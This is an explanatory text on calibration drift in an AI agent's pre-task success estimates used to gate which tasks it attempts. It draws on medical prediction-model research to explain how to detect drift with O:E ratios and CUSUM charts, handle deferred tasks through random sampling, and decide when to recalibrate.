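An agent's estimates can pass every test before the gate goes live and become wrong afterwards. Such calibration drift is well documented in medicine. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, but fewer patients died because surgery and aftercare had improved.

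In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients, with AUROCs around 0.75, but all increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overestimates grew in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Models that perform equally well at first can therefore need updating at different times.

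An engineer who checked only her agent's AUROC would have missed both problems. Her situation could also become like EuroSCORE's. As she learns to trust the agent, she may give it harder bugs, which would lower its estimates. Meanwhile, the provider may improve the model, which would raise its success rate.

### What can change

The most abrupt cause of drift is a new model version. No published study appears to have tracked an agent's pre-execution estimates on the same tasks across successive updates, so the evidence is indirect. Barkan and colleagues found less overconfidence in more capable Claude models but no such trend among GPT or Llama models, so the engineer can't assume an upgrade will improve the estimates. Further training can also change a single model's estimates a great deal. On one set of shopping tasks, Hathidara's training raised the AUROC of a small model's stated confidence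 from 0.518 to 0.728 and cut its ECE from 0.452 to 0.185. A correction fitted before that training would probably have been wrong afterwards.

An update also changes which tasks an agent succeeds at. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. On a set of short Python problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 of the problems analysed, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. The new model's confidence helped predict such failures on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions' word probabilities more often added information. An engineer who shifts all her estimates by the same amount after an update could therefore get the average right and still misjudge particular tasks.

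She may not even know that the model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured an effect that GPT-4o had on self-adapting agents when it evaluated them. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same protocol and dated model name. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, though they inferred it from the results and acknowledge that it is a single case. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) limits its conclusions to the model versions and dates it recorded for the same reason. One of its models, Sonnet 5, rejected an explicit randomness setting, so the researchers had to use the provider's default.

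A prompt can affect old and new models differently, so the engineer should retest her forecasting prompt with each new model. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a prompt that improved models' calibration when they judged whether a text was faithful to its source. Older models tended to give less accurate verdicts with this prompt, while newer ones lost little or no accuracy.

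A correction can still help after the task descriptions change, but less than before. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the input text in capitals lowered a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. The correction fitted to ordinary text reduced the error to 0.169, while one fitted to the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. The old correction therefore achieved 63% of the improvement from refitting. For a further-trained version of the model, the figure was only 38%.

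A change in the mix of tasks can affect ranking and calibration differently. In medicine, the pattern differs between predicting a patient's future and diagnosing a present illness, according to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). An agent's forecaster may lower its estimates by the right amount when new tasks are harder for a reason it can see, such as involving more files. But its estimates will probably be too high when the cause is hidden, such as an undocumented dependency.

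### An improvement that nobody sees

Suppose an agent states 70% for every task and succeeds on 35%. The engineer corrects for this by multiplying the stated odds by 0.23, which turns 70% into 35%. Her threshold is 50%, so she defers every task. The provider then releases a version that still states 70% but would succeed on 60% of the same tasks. Her correction still turns 70% into 35%, so she still defers every task. The new version would have to state more than 81% for the gate to let it start.

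Attempting every task would now have a net benefit of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, equivalent to 20 extra successes per 100 tasks. She gets none of this benefit, and her records don't show the loss because, without attempts, she has no actual or expected successes to compare.

If the agent had got worse instead, tasks that passed the gate would have started failing, and she would have noticed. A gate therefore tends to reveal overconfidence but hide underconfidence. Monitoring accepted tasks can alert her to an agent's decline, but she needs results from another source to learn that a rejected agent has improved.

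### Detecting drift in attempted tasks

Monitoring starts with a record of each task, including those that the agent doesn't attempt.

| What to record | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|
| Stated estimate, corrected estimate and threshold | To compare forecasts with results and refit the correction |
| Model version, prompt, tools, settings and step budget | To match a change in results with a change in the agent |
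| Task type and the information available to the forecaster | To find errors confined to one group |
| Decision, and the chance that the task had of being attempted | To weight any randomly chosen attempts |
| Result, grader and the date the result became known | To allow for delays and changes in grading |
| Any human changes to the agent's work | To separate the agent's success from the reviewer's |

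An engineer can detect some warning signs of drift without knowing task outcomes. *Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical AI systems, found that calibration deteriorated before ranking did. Missing inputs and late data were more closely associated with this deterioration than changes in the patients were, and often preceded it. The engineer can likewise watch for missing estimates, failed tool calls and sudden changes in the share of tasks that pass the gate.

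The simplest check on results is a rolling ratio of observed to expected successes (O:E) for the last 100 attempted tasks. If the corrected estimates for those tasks add up to 70 and the agent succeeds 60 times, the ratio is 0.86. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.01, which includes 1, so 100 tasks are too few to establish that a 10-point shortfall is real.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from an expected success rate of θ₀ to θ₁, using a 5% significance test, she needs about

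n = (1.96√(θ₀(1 − θ₀)) + 0.84√(θ₁(1 − θ₁)))² ÷ (θ₀ − θ₁)²

independent results. The table rounds these to the nearest ten.

| Expected success rate | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results needed to notice a 10-point fall | 190 | 170 | 90 |
| Results needed to notice a 5-point fall | 780 | 680 | 320 |

At ten attempts a day, she would need 17 days to collect enough results to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. These figures apply only if she knows what success rate to expect. If she instead compared the observed rates in two periods, she would need about 360 results from each.

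She could repeat the test after every task, but then chance alone would eventually trigger an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for continuous checking. The *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* paper, on monitoring surgeons, gives the rule for outcomes that either happen or don't. After each task, she adds W to a running score and resets the score to zero if it becomes negative:

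W = ln(θ₁/θ₀) after a success

W = ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) after a failure

If the expected success rate is 70% and the chart is designed to detect a fall to 60%, each success lowers the score by 0.154 and each failure raises it by 0.288. While the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the score keeps returning to zero. At 60%, it rises by an average of 0.023 per task. If she sets the alarm limit at 3, she can expect roughly one false alarm per 1,000 tasks and will detect the 10-point fall after about 100 tasks on average. A higher limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, instead choose an acceptable probability of a false alarm first, then set the limit for each hospital and measure to match it.

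To allow for tasks of different difficulty, she can use each corrected estimate as θ₀ and multiply its odds by a fixed factor to get θ₁. A factor of 0.64 turns 70% into 60%. She should also keep a second chart to detect improvements. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tracked low scores on a standard health check for newborns, using charts designed to detect either a 50% rise or a halving in the odds of a low score.

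Both the O:E ratio and a single CUSUM can miss errors that cancel out, such as when small fixes begin to succeed more often than predicted and large ones less often. *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* therefore maintains a whole calibration curve, adjusting it slightly after each new result, and uses a sliding window of adjustable length to detect growing errors. If an agent states only a few distinct values, the engineer can keep a separate O:E ratio for each common value, though each ratio will need enough tasks of its own.

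Results can also arrive late. A patch may pass its tests today and cause a fault three weeks later. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The engineer could track whether patches pass their tests while she waits to learn whether they run for a month without a fault. She should calculate the final success rate only from tasks that are at least a month old. A failure can appear at any time during the month, but a success is confirmed only at the end, so including newer tasks with known results would add only failures and make the agent look worse than it is.

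### Results missing from deferred tasks

All these checks use tasks that the agent attempted. When the engineer defers a task, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded. If a colleague fixes the bug, the fix shows that the task was feasible, but the agent might still have failed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known result.

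A related problem arises when people help the agent instead of replacing it. Suppose the agent correctly gives a 30% estimate to tasks that then go to a reviewer, who repairs half of the failed patches. The recorded success rate will be 30 + 35 = 65%, so the estimates will look far too low. If the engineer refits her correction to these records, the tasks may start to pass the gate without review, and their success rate will fall back to 30%. She can prevent this by testing each patch before anyone edits it.

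In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) describe medical models whose warnings lead doctors to prevent the predicted illness, so correct warnings later look like false alarms. In their simulations, a 16-percentage-point rise in treatment made the apparent share of correct warnings about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. They propose estimating how many illnesses the treatment prevented and correcting the results for this, which requires data on everything that affects both treatment and illness. They also cite simulations in which CUSUM monitoring became less effective as doctors trusted the model more.

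As another remedy, they discuss withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients. This gives unbiased results, but it may deprive patients of help once the model is part of standard care. The equivalent is much less troubling for many agent tasks. The engineer can let the agent attempt a random sample of deferred tasks, either in normal use with human review or in a copy of the system.

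### Attempting a random 5%

The earlier agent's gate accepts 200 of 1,000 tasks, of which 160 succeed, and defers 800, of which 190 would have succeeded. The engineer has the agent attempt a random 5% of the deferred tasks, or 40. Each represents 20 deferred tasks because it had a 1-in-20 chance of being selected. If 10 succeed, she estimates that 10 × 20 = 200 of the deferred tasks would have succeeded. Adding the 160 known successes gives an overall success rate of 36%, close to the true 35%.

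Weighting removes the bias, but 40 results are still only 40 results. The standard error of the success rate among deferred tasks is nearly 7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if the agent had attempted all 800. The large weights also make the combined sample less informative than it looks. With weights wᵢ, its effective size is

(Σwᵢ)² ÷ Σwᵢ² = 1,000² ÷ (200 × 1² + 40 × 20²) ≈ 62

The 240 results are therefore worth about as much as 62 equally weighted ones for estimating the overall success rate.

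The sample also does direct harm if the attempts take place in normal use. The 40 extra attempts would produce about 9.5 successes and 30.5 failures. At a threshold of 50%, this lowers the net benefit per task from 0.12 to about 0.10, so the engineer loses about a sixth of the gate's value to find out whether it still works. Running the attempts in a copy of the system avoids most of the harm, but she still has to pay for the computation and grading.

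A 5% sample reveals large improvements much sooner than small ones. In the earlier example, where the success rate rose from 35% to 60%, she would need about 30 sampled results to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Collecting them would take 600 tasks, and by then she would have lost the equivalent of more than 100 successes to the gate. Detecting a rise from 35% to 45% would take about 180 sampled results, or 3,600 tasks. After a known model change, she would do better to run the new version immediately on saved tasks whose solutions she already has.

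She can sample some deferred tasks at higher rates than others. For example, she could attempt 20% of those just below the threshold, with a weight of 5, and 2% of those that look hopeless, with a weight of 50. This puts more effort where a small change could reverse the decision. The selection must still be random within each group, because if colleagues choose the tasks that look promising, the estimated success rate will be too high.

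Some tasks, such as deleting a customer's records, are too dangerous to attempt at random. Because they are never randomly selected, weighting the results from other tasks can't show how the agent would do on them. If the operator can't test them in a copy of the system, she has to keep deferring them without knowing whether the agent has improved.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a complete set of results can mislead if the forecast affects what happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner,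 so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. Without it they die even sooner, which widens the difference in survival between them and patients with slower-growing tumours and raises the model's AUROC.

The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if the new policy makes outcomes worse for some group. They analyse a simple case with two kinds of patient, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same. If the new policy treats only patients with a good outlook, the change in AUROC means the following.

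| Policy before the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |

Their result on calibration seems to be an even bigger problem for anyone who monitors forecasts. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each kind of patient either the treatment decision stayed the same or the treatment made no difference. The model predicts survival under the old policy, so if it leads doctors to change a treatment that matters, survival will change and the prediction will be wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model with stable calibration is useless for treatment decisions.

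This doesn't carry over directly to deferral, because an agent's estimate is its chance of success if it attempts the task. Deferring the task hides the result but doesn't change that chance. Suppose the agent above correctly estimates 80% for its 200 good tasks and 24% for the other 800, and the company used to let it attempt everything. Adding a gate at 50% raises the net benefit from −0.30 to 0.12. The gate changes 800 decisions for the better, and the agent's estimates remain accurate. The theorem still holds, because it covers predictions for all patients, whatever treatment they received, while the gate's records cover only attempted tasks.

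The theorem does apply if the company records whether anyone fixed the bug. Suppose people fix 90% of the 800 deferred bugs. The agent's 24% estimates then look far too low, and the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.42, although far more bugs get fixed. This is the "treat everyone" row of the table, with an attempt by the agent as the treatment, so the fall in AUROC is a sign of benefit. A manager would be wrong to withdraw the gate because its forecasts no longer matched the records.

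An agent's low forecasts can also cause the failures they predict. Suppose the agent gives hard tasks low estimates, and the company therefore allows fewer steps for them. With the full step limit, the agent succeeds on 80 of 100 easy tasks and 40 of 100 hard ones. With the reduced limit, it succeeds on only 15 of the hard ones. The AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.83, while the number of completed tasks falls from 120 to 95. Something similar happens if the company defers tasks to a queue that nobody works through and counts them as failures.

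Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial that gives only some groups of caregivers access to the model. A company with several teams could give the gate to a random half of them and compare completed tasks, costs and serious failures. This comparison would also include the results of deferred tasks, which are left out when measuring the accuracy of the agent's forecasts.

### Choosing how to respond

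An alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the right correction. The table gives a reasonable starting point for an agent.

| What the engineer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Estimates at every level are off in the same direction, and the ranking is as good as before | Shift the intercept |
| High and low estimates are wrong in different ways, or only some kinds of task have changed | Refit the slope, or fit a separate correction for each kind of task, once there are enough results |
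| Accepted tasks succeed less often than the threshold requires | Withdraw the gate and send the tasks to people until she finds the cause |
| The model, the tools or the forecasting prompt is about to change | Revalidate from scratch before the change goes live |
| A tool has broken or the grader has changed | Repair the fault and leave the correction alone |

Medical evidence supports starting with the intercept. In simulations with a changing event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that the intercept of a model that was not updated moved steadily away from zero, while its slope stayed within 0.02 of the ideal value. When the event rate was constant, updating the model made both its intercept and its slope worse than not updating it.

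Researchers disagree about how often to update. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration performed best and depended least on the exact schedule. Davis and colleagues recommend responding to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule. The amount of data matters in either case. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 Covid-19 patients, because a short window follows changes quickly but may contain too few cases. If the engineer refits her intercept to 50 tasks with a true success rate of 70%, chance alone will typically move it by the equivalent of 6 or 7 percentage points. With 500 tasks, it will typically move by about 2. Few teams have enough tasks for frequent updates, so most should wait for an alarm and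 then update using only results from after the change.

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* for looking for the cause before making any such adjustment. They imagine a cancer recurrence model from Hospital A that predicts inaccurately at Hospital B because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, recalibrating the model there will make it worse for most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong even at Hospital B. A real prostate cancer model underestimated risk partly because doctors had begun taking twelve tissue samples instead of six and so found more cancers. Any hospital that makes the same change can use that explanation, but a new intercept applies only to the hospital that fitted it.

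Their objection is especially important for an agent behind a gate. Suppose a broken search tool cuts the agent's success rate from 70% to 35% for two weeks, and the engineer recalibrates the agent's estimates to match. With a threshold of 50%, she now defers every task. Once someone repairs the tool, the agent could again succeed on 70% of tasks, but the gate blocks the attempts that would show this. Until she notices, she forgoes a net benefit of 0.40 per task. Withdrawing the gate during the fault would have done less damage, because she would have restored the old correction once the tool worked again.

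Swaminathan and colleagues don't reject recalibration, and they accept that a full investigation may take data and expertise that a hospital lacks. They also consider validating separately at every site impractical, because about 5,000 US hospitals have intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds. These limits matter less for agents. A company can run a new version on its saved tasks within days, so the engineer can follow both pieces of advice. When an alarm sounds, she sends the affected tasks to people, checks the log for a change in the model, tools, grader or task mix, and reruns saved tasks with the suspected change reversed. If the old success rate returns, she has probably found the cause.
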